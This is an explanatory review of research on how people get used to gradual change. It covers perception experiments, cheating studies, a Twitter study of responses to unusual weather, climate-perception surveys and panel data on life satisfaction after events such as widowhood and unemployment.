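In their dot experiments, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots in steps for some students and in a single drop, from 50% to 6%, for others. The two groups ended with about the same idea of blue. This seems to contradict the common comparison of public indifference to slow change with a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms gradually, which implies that people would object to a change if it came all at once. But there were only 37 students in three groups, and the margin of error allows for a difference of about a third of the whole effect.

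Even identical results in the two groups would not settle the question, because the researchers compared them long after the change was over. Both groups saw the same mix of dots from trial 351 onwards, and the comparison used roughly the last 200 of 800 trials. Under the updating rule, gradual and sudden change lead to the same final judgments, but people may protest only when the change is sudden.

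Sometimes people don't notice a slow change, so their standard of what is normal need not have shifted. In *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people pictures that changed gradually over 12 seconds, and viewers often missed the change even when they were looking for one. A sudden change causes a flicker that attracts the eye, but viewers can detect a slow fade only by comparing the picture with their memory of it. Someone who missed the fade might well object if shown the two versions side by side, whereas someone whose standard had shifted would see the difference and think the new version ordinary.

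*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the most direct experiments on whether people object to worsening conduct. In four studies, participants had the job of catching other people cheating. The cheating either grew worse little by little or jumped to a worse level at once, and participants were less likely to criticize it when it had grown gradually. A moving reference point would produce this result, since each small step looks minor beside the last. Embarrassment would too, because someone who let the previous step pass has to explain why this one is different.

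These findings need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them heavily. Other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's other papers, and her co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a project in which they state who collected the data for each joint study and whether they intend to retract it. The project has a page for the 2009 paper. This is a reason not to base a general claim about gradual change on the paper, though it isn't evidence that the paper is flawed.

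*How unethical behavior becomes habit*, by Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, describes an experiment on people's own cheating. Participants solved problems over three rounds and could lie about how many they had solved. According to the account that the website Big Think quotes, half cheated when a problem was worth 25 cents, and 60% cheated in the last round, when it was worth $2.50. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated for $2.50. The gradual rise in stakes may not fully explain this gap, because only the first group had earlier chances to cheat. Having cheated once may make it easier to cheat again even if the stakes never change.

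Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tested the effect of repetition alone. Participants advised a partner on how much money a jar of pennies contained, and could sometimes earn more by misleading the partner. When they stood to gain from lying, their lies grew larger as the task went on. Brain scans of some participants showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as the lying continued, and a larger drop in the response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next occasion. This resembles habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and suggests how people might come to do things they would have refused to do at the start. But the study had no group that faced a sudden change, and it examined people's own conduct, whereas the public mostly watches what others do.

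### Making a slow change look sudden

If people overlook slow change partly because no single step stands out, showing them the record in a different form might help. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* by showing people one of two kinds of graph about an invented town, Townsville, from 1939 to 2019. One kind plotted the average winter temperature, and the other showed only whether the local lake froze each year. The researchers built the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.7.

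The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and analysed 766 people's answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, and people who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although their graph showed no temperatures. The gap remained when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people's failure to see the trend doesn't explain it.

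Liu and colleagues think that yes/no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In a second experiment, they asked 392 people whether a graph contained a point where the pattern changed sharply. The researchers had generated every graph with a steady trend, but 73% of people shown a lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those shown a temperature graph. People who reported a sharp change also rated the impact of climate change higher (7.65 against 6.7).

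The same illusion appeared in a statistical model that estimated the most likely year of an abrupt change. If the chance that the lake freezes falls smoothly over eighty years from nearly certain to nearly zero, the graph will show mostly frozen winters on the left and mostly ice-free ones on the right, which looks much like a high rate of freezing followed by a low one. Temperatures vary a good deal from winter to winter, so the model can attribute a slow drift to that variation. When the researchers made the model assume that winters varied less than they really did, it found more abrupt changes in the temperatures too.

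Some of the difference may arise because people find losing ice-skating sadder than losing a few degrees of cold. To test this, the researchers gave the same yes/no graph neutral labels ("Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F"). The labels mattered mainly when the trend was faint. The results also held for five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.76 for freezing and 6.71 for temperature, though the researchers had chosen the lakes with the strongest trends.

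People can perceive a slow change more readily if someone records it as a series of events. In the city where software decides a growing share of benefit claims, a chart marking each year in which a given office still had a human decision-maker might alarm people more than a rising percentage, though nobody has tested this. The graphs also showed participants eighty years of winters at a glance, which residents don't normally see. Participants took about two minutes in a single sitting, while a resident experiences one winter at a time and may be used to ice-free lakes by the time the pattern is clear. Liu and colleagues leave open whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that had abruptly stopped freezing.

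### From trials to years

The dot experiments can't show how quickly even the young adults who took part would adjust to social change. Levari and colleagues compared the first 200 answers with the last 200, so the shift in judgment could have been complete soon after the mix of dots changed or still under way at the end. The experiments were also short. Professionals in the blood-cell experiment made 720 judgments in about 40 minutes, so blast cells were rare for only around 13 minutes in each run.

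The number of exposures can't be converted directly into years either. At one exposure a year, a shift that took hundreds of trials would take centuries, but Moore and colleagues found that the shift took about five years for unusual temperatures. People evidently give more weight to a week of strange weather than to a purple dot shown for half a second, and they may keep thinking and talking about the weather for months.

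During the laboratory task, the recent dots are almost the only relevant past a student can compare a new dot with. A voter judging a new use of AI can draw on years of other experience, on what friends say and on news reports about how things used to be, and some of these will keep the old standard in place. It is also unclear how long the shift lasts. Albrecht and Spektor point out that the theories leave open whether people restructure the category or only respond to what they have just seen. Levari and colleagues tested everyone in a single session, so their experiments don't show whether a student who had come to see purple dots as blue still did so the next morning.

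## Social media posts about unusual weather

People comment on the weather unprompted, and social media keeps a dated record of those comments. Moore and colleagues used this record to estimate how many years it takes for unusual temperatures to stop seeming unusual. They obtained every tweet posted from a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million users.

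### Counting tweets about the weather

Moore and colleagues drew up a list of weather words and counted any tweet that contained at least one of them. This method counts complaints about the cold, but also tweets by people who feel "under the weather", a phrase that Young, Arthur and Williams (2024), in *The Language of Weather*, found in about 1% of British tweets containing the word "weather". Moore's team checked the sorting by reading 6,000 tweets. The remaining errors would matter little as long as they were about as common in ordinary weeks as in unusual ones.

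They also needed a fixed baseline for measuring how the weather had changed in each place. For every county and week of the year, they averaged the temperatures from 1981 to 1990, the first ten years in their weather records. A week's anomaly is the difference between its temperature and that average. The average is only a reference point, so it works whether or not Twitter users remembered the 1980s.

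The study was possible because temperatures had changed unevenly since then. Suppose two counties in the same state both had highs of 2°C in the third week of January in the 1980s, and both have highs of −1°C this year. In the first county, highs that week have been −1°C for the past five years. In the second, they stayed at 2°C until this year. If people in the first county post fewer tweets about the weather than people in the second, relative to what is usual for each county, the first county's recent cold Januaries are a likely reason.

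Moore and colleagues made this comparison across the country with a regression that predicts the logarithm of the number of weather tweets in a county in a given week. It includes an indicator variable (a "fixed effect") for each county, which accounts for anything permanent about the place, such as a local habit of talking about the weather. Indicators for each state in each calendar month account for the normal seasons there, and indicators for each year account for changes common to the whole country, such as declining interest in Twitter. The regression also controls for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

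Moore and colleagues estimated the fading from places and weeks with different histories. Because they included year indicators, the fading can't be a nationwide decline in weather tweets between 2014 and 2016, although *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) describes it that way.

### How fast the comments faded

People commented more on a given temperature where it was unusual for the time of year than where it was typical. At around 22°C, unusually warm and unusually cool weather drew equal numbers of comments. In cold weather people commented mainly when it was colder than usual, and in hot weather when it was hotter than usual. People in counties that had been warmer than their 1980s average over the previous five years commented less on warm weeks and more on cold ones, as one would expect if their idea of normal had become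 warmer.

To measure how quickly it moved, the researchers used a distributed lag model. This kind of regression estimates the effect on this year's comments of this year's anomaly and, separately, of the anomalies in the same week of each of the previous 15 years. Suppose a drop of 3°C raises the number of weather tweets by 10% in the year it happens, and the same drop two, three, four or five years ago lowers this year's number by 2.5% each. In a county where the week has now been cold for more than five years in a row, the four reductions cancel the increase, so people comment no more than they did before the cold began. (The percentages are invented.)

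Because people reacted differently at the two ends of the thermometer, Moore and colleagues ran the model separately on cold weeks and on weeks of humid heat:

| | Cold weeks | Hot and humid weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Which weeks | Average high below 13.6°C (56°F) | Average high above 28.3°C (83°F), with humidity above 80% |
| Example | 3°C colder than in the 1980s | 3°C hotter than in the 1980s |
| How common | About one week in five was at least this much colder | About one in twenty was at least this much hotter |
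| First reaction | More weather tweets | More weather tweets |
| With repetition | No longer remarkable after about five years | Faster fading, less precisely estimated |
| Mood | Worse, with no sign of recovery | Worse, with no sign of recovery |

The five-year figure thus depends more on cold than on heat, which is awkward for a study mainly about global warming. Unusually mild weeks in the cold season provide some evidence about warming, because they produced the reverse of the cold result. When the researchers dropped the humidity requirement from the hot sample, the first reaction was smaller and the estimates of fading became very uncertain. They suggest that this is because humidity makes heat unpleasant, or because the requirement had excluded hot south-western states such as Texas and Arizona, where most people have air conditioning.

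People posted less about unusual weather when they had experienced similar weather two to eight years earlier, but similar weather in the previous year apparently had no such effect. It would be strange for people to remember the winter before last and forget the last one, so the method may explain this result. The model requires effects to change smoothly from one year to the next. Because unusual weather in the current year increases comments and weather from two or more years ago reduces them, the estimated effect has to cross zero in between, at about the previous year. The two-year starting point is therefore less certain than the general finding that people rely on the recent past.

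### Mood after the comments stopped

Moore and colleagues measured mood using only tweets that contained no weather words, and found evidence that unusual temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years. If they had used the weather tweets, a fall in complaints about the cold could have looked like an improvement in mood. Two standard programs, VADER and LIWC, scored the positive and negative words in each tweet, and the researchers subtracted the negative score from the positive one.

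Cold and humid heat both had this effect, and the researchers found no sign of recovery over the 15 years. They add that if people expect bad weather and still don't suffer less from it, individuals probably have limited ways to cope.

Young and colleagues scored the mood of about 400,000 British tweets from 2021 that mentioned the weather, and compared each day's weather with the local average for the previous ten years. Mood was best at about 1.5 standard deviations above the local average and became negative beyond two, which is 22.4°C in Glasgow but 27.9°C in London. Northerners and southerners reacted differently to the same temperature, but adjusting for local climate and for northerners' habit of expressing feelings more strongly raised the correlation between the two regions' reactions from 0.78 to 0.93. Glaswegians therefore seem to find the weather too hot at a lower temperature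 than Londoners do.

Both results could be right. Young and colleagues scored tweets about the weather, and someone who calls a day horrible may be comparing it with what they expected. Moore and colleagues scored tweets about other subjects, which could show discomfort even when the weather was no surprise. The time scales also differ, because Moore and colleagues tested for adaptation within 15 years, whereas Glasgow has been cooler than London for as long as anyone has lived there. People have had time to build different houses, buy different clothes and move away if they dislike the climate.

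Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues (2025) also found, in a much larger study, that heat makes people's posts more negative. Across over 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries, temperatures above 35°C lowered mood by 25% in low- and middle-income countries and by 8.1% in high-income ones. The difference suggests that wealth gives some protection. But the posts span a single year, as Dizikes (2025) notes in *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*, so they can't show whether the effect weakens as people live through more hot years.

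### A baseline that follows the weather

Moore and colleagues turned their estimates into a formula for what people expect. For a given county and week of the year:

baseline in year y = w₂ × T(y−2) + w₃ × T(y−3) + … + w₈ × T(y−8)

Here T(y−2) is the temperature in the same county and week two years earlier, and so on back to eight years. The weights come from the lag model. If β_k is the estimated effect on today's comments of an anomaly k years ago, then

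w_k = β_k / (β₂ + β₃ + … + β₈)

so the weights add up to 1, and a year counts for more if its weather did more to reduce people's comments. Years two to four have the most weight. The researchers took the weights from the cold sample because those estimates were more precise and implied slower adjustment, so any error should make people seem slower to adjust than they are.

The formula is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the weights for years two to eight are 20%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 5%. (These are invented, but like the real ones they favour years two to four.) In 2027, the third week of January becomes 3°C colder in some county and stays that way:

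| Year | Share of the baseline from the colder years | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 3.0°C |
| 2028 | 0% | 3.0°C |
| 2029 | 20% | 2.4°C |
| 2030 | 45% | 1.7°C |
| 2031 | 65% | 1.1°C |
| 2032 | 75% | 0.8°C |
| 2033 | 85% | 0.5°C |
| 2034 | 95% | 0.2°C |
| 2035 | 100% | 0°C |

After five years, in 2032, a quarter of the surprise is left. That little would be hard to detect in noisy data, so the weather could seem unremarkable after five years even if the reference point takes eight years to catch up completely.

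If the week warms gradually instead, the surprise levels off, as it does under the simple updating rule. With these weights, the remembered weather is on average about four years old, so a week that warms by 0.05°C a year will be only about 0.2°C warmer than people expect. That holds even after eighty years, when the week is 4°C warmer than at the start. The updating rule gives the same gap if the reference point moves about 24% of the way to current conditions each year. Other weights would put that figure between 12.5% and 50%, because the window runs from two to eight years.

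Moore and colleagues applied their formula to 40 simulations of the climate up to 2100 under RCP 8.5, a high-emissions scenario. The simulations differ only in natural variability. The United States becomes much warmer than its 1981–2010 average, but the average year is only slightly warmer than expected under the moving baseline, and 26% of years are cooler than expected.

People with this reference point would still find about three years in four warmer than they expected, compared with about half in a climate that wasn't changing. Moore and colleagues conclude that the anomalies are not clearly distinguishable from zero. That seems right for any one year, but someone who kept count would notice that most years were warmer than expected.

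The projection also assumes that people will use the same weights in 2090 as in 2015. The researchers point out that a high-emissions future would bring temperatures outside the range of their data, where the limits of the human body could produce reactions the model doesn't include. With slower warming, the gap between the weather and people's expectations would be even smaller.

Climate Central, an organisation that publicises climate science, worked with the researchers to apply the baseline to the winter of 2018–19. Nationally, December and January were warmer than the twentieth-century average, but many people thought the winter was harsh. Of 239 locations, 159 had more cold weeks when measured against the weighted baseline for 2011–2017 than against the average for 1880–1929. Climate Central describes this as what residents "perceived", but it calculated this from the formula without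 asking them.

### Other reasons for posting less

The model compares counties and weeks and doesn't follow individuals. People who hate the cold may have moved away from counties that had several bad winters, or stopped using Twitter. Those who remained would complain less even if nobody had got used to the cold. The mood results count against this explanation. People who mind the cold less should also write more cheerful tweets during cold weeks, but the analysis found no such improvement.

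It is harder to rule out that people still notice the cold but no longer think it worth mentioning. People tweet for an audience, and someone in the fifth cold January in a row may feel the cold as much as ever but assume that the neighbours already know. The mood results can't settle this, because they would look the same whether people had changed their idea of a normal January or only their idea of what is worth posting. Stevens raised the same kind of objection to Helson. The two changes may have similar effects on public pressure, since politicians don't hear about the cold in either case. But a person who has only stopped mentioning the cold can still answer a pollster accurately, while a person whose reference point has moved may not.

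Bad weather also markedly increased social media use in the United States, according to *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity* (Minor, Moro and Obradovich, 2023), a study of over three and a half billion Facebook and Twitter posts from 2009 to 2016. Moore and colleagues controlled for the number of Twitter users in a county but apparently not for how much each user posted, so some of the extra weather tweets in a cold week may come from people who are stuck indoors and posting more about everything. That could explain part of the first reaction. It would explain the fading only if people went back to their usual activities as the cold years continued, which would be a kind of coping that didn't improve their mood.

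News coverage is another possible explanation. If editors lose interest in cold Januaries after a few years, fewer people may be prompted to tweet about them. Moore and colleagues estimated from a sample of tweets that media organisations accounted for under 5% of their data, so the organisations' own tweets can't explain the result, but their influence on other people's tweets is unknown. If that influence is large, the five years might reflect how quickly editors lose interest as much as how quickly people forget.

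Automated accounts are probably less of a problem, because an account that posts a reading every hour posts as often in an ordinary week as in an unusual one. Young and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the British tweets they had collected, mostly because the tweets came from weather stations and similar accounts. If automated accounts were common in the American data, they would make the reaction to unusual weather look smaller in percentage terms, but they would not make it appear to fade.

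No one seems to have published a re-estimate of the five-year figure using another platform, another country or later years. Young and colleagues say that expectations may shift over time as well as between places, but that their data don't cover a long enough period to find out. Repeating the study would be harder now because Twitter has ended the academic access programme they used to collect tweets. They report that Weaver, Williams and Arthur (2021) found that people describe the same wind speed as stronger or weaker depending on how windy their area usually is. This supports the idea of a local reference point but does not measure how quickly that point changes.

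### Storms, algae and other extremes

Moore and colleagues limit their conclusions to average temperatures and say that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. A single hurricane can do far more damage than a week 3°C colder than usual, which mostly raises heating bills.

*Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (2023) compared the number of tweets about climate change right after each hurricane's impact with the average for the 30 days before it, and found a significant rise. On randomly chosen dates, the change stayed below 20%. This shows that hurricanes prompt discussion, including of their possible causes. It doesn't show whether people get used to hurricanes, which would require knowing whether a fifth hurricane in five years prompts as much discussion as the first.

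There is some evidence that repeated extremes also lose their effect. According to Young and colleagues, a 2022 study of public transit agencies by Zhang found that extreme weather events become less notable as they become more frequent. The study covered agencies rather than the public, though, and the agencies may have stopped reacting because they had already prepared.

Comments can also fade during a single event. *Using Localized Twitter Activity for Red Tide Impact Assessment* (2021) tracked tweets about a red tide, a bloom of harmful algae, and found that the number of tweets fell faster than the intensity of the bloom, especially after a peak in September. The paper suggests that people may have lost interest through "compassion fatigue" while the bloom continued, but notes that this should mainly apply to people living further away, whereas the study covered the affected areas. A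 reference point based on the weather of two to eight years ago can't explain fading within weeks. The bloom may have stopped being news, which is a reason to suspect that some of the fading over years has the same cause.

### Asking people directly

People in surveys can often tell that the climate is warming, which should be hard if they judged it only against the last few years. Peter Howe, a geographer who studies how people perceive climate, told WIRED when the Twitter study came out that its effect was real, but that it raised questions about how comments relate to perceptions and opinions. People in his own surveys, which cover 89 countries, had been able to tell when overall temperatures were rising.

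American surveys suggest the same. In *Hot dry days increase perceived experience with global warming* (2021), Howe and his co-authors compared 13,607 people's answers about whether they had experienced global warming with local trends in seven climate indicators from 2008 to 2015. More hot, dry days made people more likely to say they had. *Science, Scientists, and Local Weather*, based on a 2009 survey by the Pew Research Center, concludes that long-term trends in local summer temperatures influence perceptions of global warming. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people's memory of the weather goes back only eight years.

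However, people answering a survey about global warming can also draw on the news and their political loyalties, not just their memory of the weather. Howe told WIRED that beliefs about climate change affect what people think they have experienced more than the weather affects their beliefs. Some of their apparent skill at detecting warming may therefore come from already knowing that the world is warming. The results on hot, dry days are harder to explain this way, because the answers varied with local conditions. Hyde and Albarracín cite a review of 73 papers that found some evidence that experience of the weather affects climate beliefs, but also many null results, especially in the studies best able to identify causes.

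Hyde and Albarracín tried to separate the heat people feel from what they hear about it. In December 2022 they asked 1,605 American adults how that year's excessive daytime heat across the country compared with previous years, and 56% said it was worse, 37% about the same and 7% better. They then counted the days in 2022 on which each person's county had broken its temperature record for the date. People can't feel whether a day breaks a record. For example, three days at 100°F (38°C) in Philadelphia would break no daily records in the first week of July but three in the last week, because of the dates on which earlier heat waves happened to fall.

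Each record heat day moved people's answers by 0.008 points towards "much worse" on a five-point scale, after the researchers controlled for average temperatures, the number of very hot days, politics and demographic differences. The average person had lived through 7.2 such days, for a total shift of about 0.06 points. Sixteen record days moved answers by about as much as the gap between Democrats and independents. Albarracín said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Experiencing Record-Breaking Heat Days Affects Perception of Weather Trends* that people care whether a day "gets the big red stamp".

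The researchers found no significant effect of "abnormal heat", meaning how far the year's temperatures in a county exceeded their 1949–2021 average. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that people notice records and miss warming. A typical difference between counties in abnormal heat could have changed people's answers by almost 0.1 points or not at all, while a typical difference in record days changed them by 0.05. Moore and colleagues' result also gives a reason to expect little effect from this measure, because hardly anyone compares the summer with an average that starts in 1949. A fairer test would compare 2022 with the moving baseline.

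Moore and colleagues did a similar analysis of beliefs about climate change, which they call an initial investigation and which compares counties at one time. They found that belief was related to how warm counties were relative to the moving baseline, even after accounting for warming since the 1980s and differences between states. Hyde and Albarracín found in their survey that record days had no significant effect on whether people believed that climate change was happening. They think this belief is too closely tied to political identity to respond to a hot day.

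Even so, a daily record may do for the public what the twentieth-century average does for climatologists, because it compares today's temperature with the highest for that date in the station's history, which might have been set seventy years ago. Like graphs of whether a lake froze, a record also presents gradual change as a distinct event with a date. In the survey, records set in January, February, April and September had the clearest effects, perhaps because news reports give more attention to a hot day when people expect a cold one, although the researchers caution that one year of noisy data can't establish this.

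Public worry about the climate rose while people were getting used to the weather. According to surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication that WIRED reported, the share of Americans who were worried rose by 16 percentage points, to nearly 70%, in the five years after 2013, which include the whole period of the Twitter data. Among conservative Republicans it rose from 14% to 32%. Moore told WIRED that her results meant only that people's own experience of the weather couldn't be relied on to convince them of climate change by itself. They could still come to believe in it, she said, because that experience isn't the main information they use.

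## Panel surveys of life satisfaction after major events

Panel surveys ask the same people the same question year after year, so they can show whether a particular person got over an event. The Twitter data can't show this for a run of bad winters, because they compare counties. Economists and psychologists have used panel surveys to study hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness or life satisfaction towards its earlier level after something good or bad happens.

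The most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which was not a panel survey. It compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes with 22 who hadn't and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in everyday events. The paralysed people rated their happiness above the middle of the scale. For years, psychologists cited the study as evidence that people adapt to almost anything.

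The paralysed people were a good deal less happy than the comparison group. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* recalculated the gap from the original data and put it at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The lottery result is weak because the groups were small. With 22 people in each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so winning could have made people noticeably happier without the difference showing up in the results.

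Neither result shows how quickly people adapted, because the researchers had no earlier answers to compare with. Outgoing people may be both happier and more likely to do things that lead to spinal injuries, so even a large loss of happiness could leave only a modest gap after the accident. Silver (1982) followed people with spinal injuries over time. A week after the accident they reported strong negative emotions, and two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. That change was quick, but someone can feel more happy than sad and still be less happy than before the accident.

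### Following the same people

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) uses a panel survey in which Germans rate their satisfaction with their lives every year, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The sample covers 1984 to 2003 and contains over 130,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60, with different age limits for widowhood and childbirth.

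A fixed-effects regression gives each person a constant, which stands for that person's usual life satisfaction, and estimates how far people depart from it in each year around an event. Suppose Greta usually rates her life satisfaction 7. She loses her job and answers 6 in her first year of unemployment, 6 in the second and 6.5 in the third. Her departures are −1, −1 and −0.5, so by the third year she has recovered half of what she lost. The regression averages such paths over everyone, after allowing for age, health, income and other circumstances. Estimates for the years after an event are called lags, and those for the years before it are called leads. If people never adapt, all the lags are about the same size, and if they adapt completely, the later ones are zero.

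The estimated path of life satisfaction during unemployment includes only people who are still unemployed. When someone finds work, the regression attributes any improvement to the job, not to adaptation. Likewise, the marriage path includes only people who stay married. The method is therefore well suited to studying whether people get used to a condition that lasts.

The table gives the German results in points on the 0–10 scale. Figures in brackets do not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

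| Germany | Year before | 1st year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, women | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.18 | (−0.01) | (−0.05) | (−0.04) | −0.16 |
| Marriage, men | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.12 | (0.02) | (0.07) | (0.01) | (−0.08) |
| Divorce, women | (−0.02) | (−0.05) | (0.00) | (−0.05) | (0.10) | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Divorce, men | −0.49 | (−0.07) | (0.14) | (0.21) | (0.14) | (0.28) | 0.56 |
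| Widowhood, women | −0.53 | −1.02 | −0.32 | (0.00) | (0.10) | (0.16) | 0.32 |
| Widowhood, men | (−0.14) | −1.02 | (−0.21) | (−0.27) | (−0.09) | (0.09) | 0.31 |
| Childbirth, women | 0.20 | 0.18 | (−0.08) | −0.20 | −0.17 | (−0.12) | (−0.05) |
| Childbirth, men | 0.10 | (0.06) | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.16 | (−0.06) |
| Layoff, women | (−0.14) | −0.14 | (0.02) | (0.08) | (0.15) | 0.18 | (0.00) |
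| Layoff, men | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.20 | (0.01) | (0.01) | (−0.11) | (0.06) |
| Unemployment, women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.49 | (−0.34) | (−0.15) |
| Unemployment, men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.67 | −0.85 | −0.52 |

The death of a spouse had the largest effect, a loss of one point, which is more than half a standard deviation on the German scale (about 1.8 points). Most of that loss had disappeared by the second year. Women's gain from marriage halved between the first year and the second and had vanished by the third. The updating rule would produce this pattern if the reference point moved a little over halfway to current conditions each year. The effect of a layoff was smaller and disappeared within a year or two. Parents' life satisfaction fell below its usual level once the child was about two and returned to it only after the child turned five.

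Unemployment was the exception. Men who were still out of work in the fifth year were, if anything, further below their usual level of life satisfaction than in the first. Clark and colleagues found that women's satisfaction fell less and showed some sign of recovery after four years, though very few women in the sample stayed unemployed that long.

Clark and Georgellis (2012), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, applied the method to a British panel of eighteen annual surveys, thirteen of which included a question on life satisfaction. The British scale runs from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3, so one point is a larger difference than in the German table.

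| Britain | Year before | 1st year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, women | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.17 | (0.15) | (0.04) | (−0.04) |
| Marriage, men | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | (0.12) | (0.07) | (0.03) |
| Divorce, women | −0.33 | (−0.11) | (−0.04) | (0.07) | (0.13) | (0.17) | (0.13) |
| Divorce, men | −0.38 | (−0.13) | (−0.06) | (0.04) | (−0.20) | (−0.08) | (0.02) |
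| Widowhood, women | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.39 | −0.42 | (−0.06) | (−0.22) | (−0.08) |
| Widowhood, men | −0.23 | −0.40 | (0.03) | (0.04) | (−0.12) | (−0.27) | (0.03) |
| Childbirth, women | 0.21 | 0.22 | (0.01) | (−0.06) | (−0.02) | (0.02) | (0.04) |
| Childbirth, men | (0.06) | (0.06) | (−0.07) | (−0.10) | (−0.01) | (−0.11) | (0.01) |
| Unemployment, women | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.33 | (−0.20), all later years | | | |
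| Unemployment, men | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.46 | −0.31 | (−0.27) | −0.64 | −1.00 |

The events fall into the same order, but British respondents took longer to adapt to some of them. The gain in life satisfaction from marriage lasted about three years instead of two, and widows remained well below their usual level for three years. Unemployed men again showed no recovery.

### Half-lives in months

Annual interviews are too coarse to time a quick recovery, since the "first year" mixes someone bereaved last week with someone bereaved eleven months ago. Kimball, Nunn and Silverman (2015), in *Accounting for Adaptation in the Economics of Happiness*, used an American panel of people over 50 that records the month of many events. Each person has an interview only every two years, but across the panel the interviews fall at every possible distance from the event, so the researchers could piece together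 a monthly path. They measured mood, not life satisfaction, with a score from 0 to 100 based on whether respondents felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad and felt depressed for much of the past week.

Kimball and colleagues split the effect of an event into a permanent part P and a temporary part T that shrinks at a constant rate δ:

change in mood after t years = P + T × e^(−δt)

The half-life of the temporary part is ln 2 / δ. Kimball and colleagues give a range of about 2 to 13 months. The half-lives below are calculated from their estimates of δ:

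| Event | Temporary effect | Permanent effect | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse who had life insurance | −24.5 | +1.3 | 12 months |
| Involuntary retirement | −3.8 | −0.3 | 10 months |
| Stroke | −4.3 | −1.7 | 7 months |
| Unemployment | −5.7 | −0.2 | 7 months |
| Entering a nursing home | −10.5 | −3.1 | 6 months |
| Cancer | −7.6 | −0.6 | 3 months |
| Death of a mother | −14.3 | +0.4 | under 2 months |

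Some of these half-life estimates are very uncertain. The half-life for unemployment could be anywhere from about four months to more than two years, within the margin of error. The split between temporary and permanent effects is more informative. Stroke and entry into a nursing home cause a lasting loss of life satisfaction, whereas the permanent effect of losing a spouse is close to zero. Stroke and unemployment have the same half-life, but people who have had a stroke recover less of their lost satisfaction than people who have become unemployed.

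Americans who lose their jobs seem to recover almost fully, while unemployed German men don't recover at all. The main reason is probably that Kimball and colleagues follow everyone who lost a job, including people who later found another one or retired, while Clark and colleagues follow only those who remain out of work. The studies also use different measures. Luhmann and colleagues (2012) reviewed many studies and found that life events generally affect people's overall evaluation of their lives more than their mood.

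Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga's *The half-life of happiness* (2015) examines a large experiment in Latin America that gave better housing to extremely poor slum dwellers. The new houses made people considerably more satisfied, but about 60% of the gain had disappeared after an average of eight months. If the gain shrank by the same proportion each month, its half-life was about six months. The families still had the houses, so they had adapted to a lasting improvement, even though it met a basic need.

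Other studies have found slower recoveries in the German panel. The psychologist Richard Lucas reviewed the German and British evidence in 2007. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, he concluded that people on average return to their earlier level of life satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying but take about seven years after losing a spouse. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, which Lucas co-wrote, gives about eight years for widowhood, and even then the recovery was not quite complete. Yet Lucas also co-wrote the 2008 study, in which the effect of widowhood had largely gone after two years. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline.

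### Objections to the estimates

Life satisfaction falls before many of these events. German men were already a quarter of a point below their usual level three to four years before a divorce, and German women were half a point below theirs in the year before a husband's death, when many were presumably caring for him. These early declines make it harder to define a return to normal. A man who answers 7 for five years and then 6 for the two years in which his marriage falls apart averages 6.7 as a married man. If he answers 6.7 five years after the divorce, a method that compares him with all his married years will count him as fully recovered, although he is less satisfied than he was before the marriage began to fail.

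The 2008 study estimated satisfaction before and after an event in separate regressions, so the bad years before the event counted as part of the normal level when the researchers measured the years after it. Clark and Georgellis later wrote that combining the two sets of estimates in one graph had been incorrect. With British data they estimated both together, and the overall pattern hardly changed. But German men who had been divorced for five years or more appeared to be 0.56 points more satisfied than usual, while the corresponding British figure was 0.02. A low baseline could explain part of the German surplus, although the countries may simply differ.

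The researchers also treated adaptation as complete when a later estimate was no longer statistically different from zero. An estimate can lose significance because few people are left in the group, even if nobody has recovered. German women in their fifth year of unemployment were 0.34 points below their usual level, the same as in the second and third years, but only the earlier figures were statistically significant. Clark and Georgellis therefore also tested whether the later effect differed from the effect at the time of the event. It did for marriage and widowhood (immediately for widowed men, after three years for widowed women), but not for unemployment.

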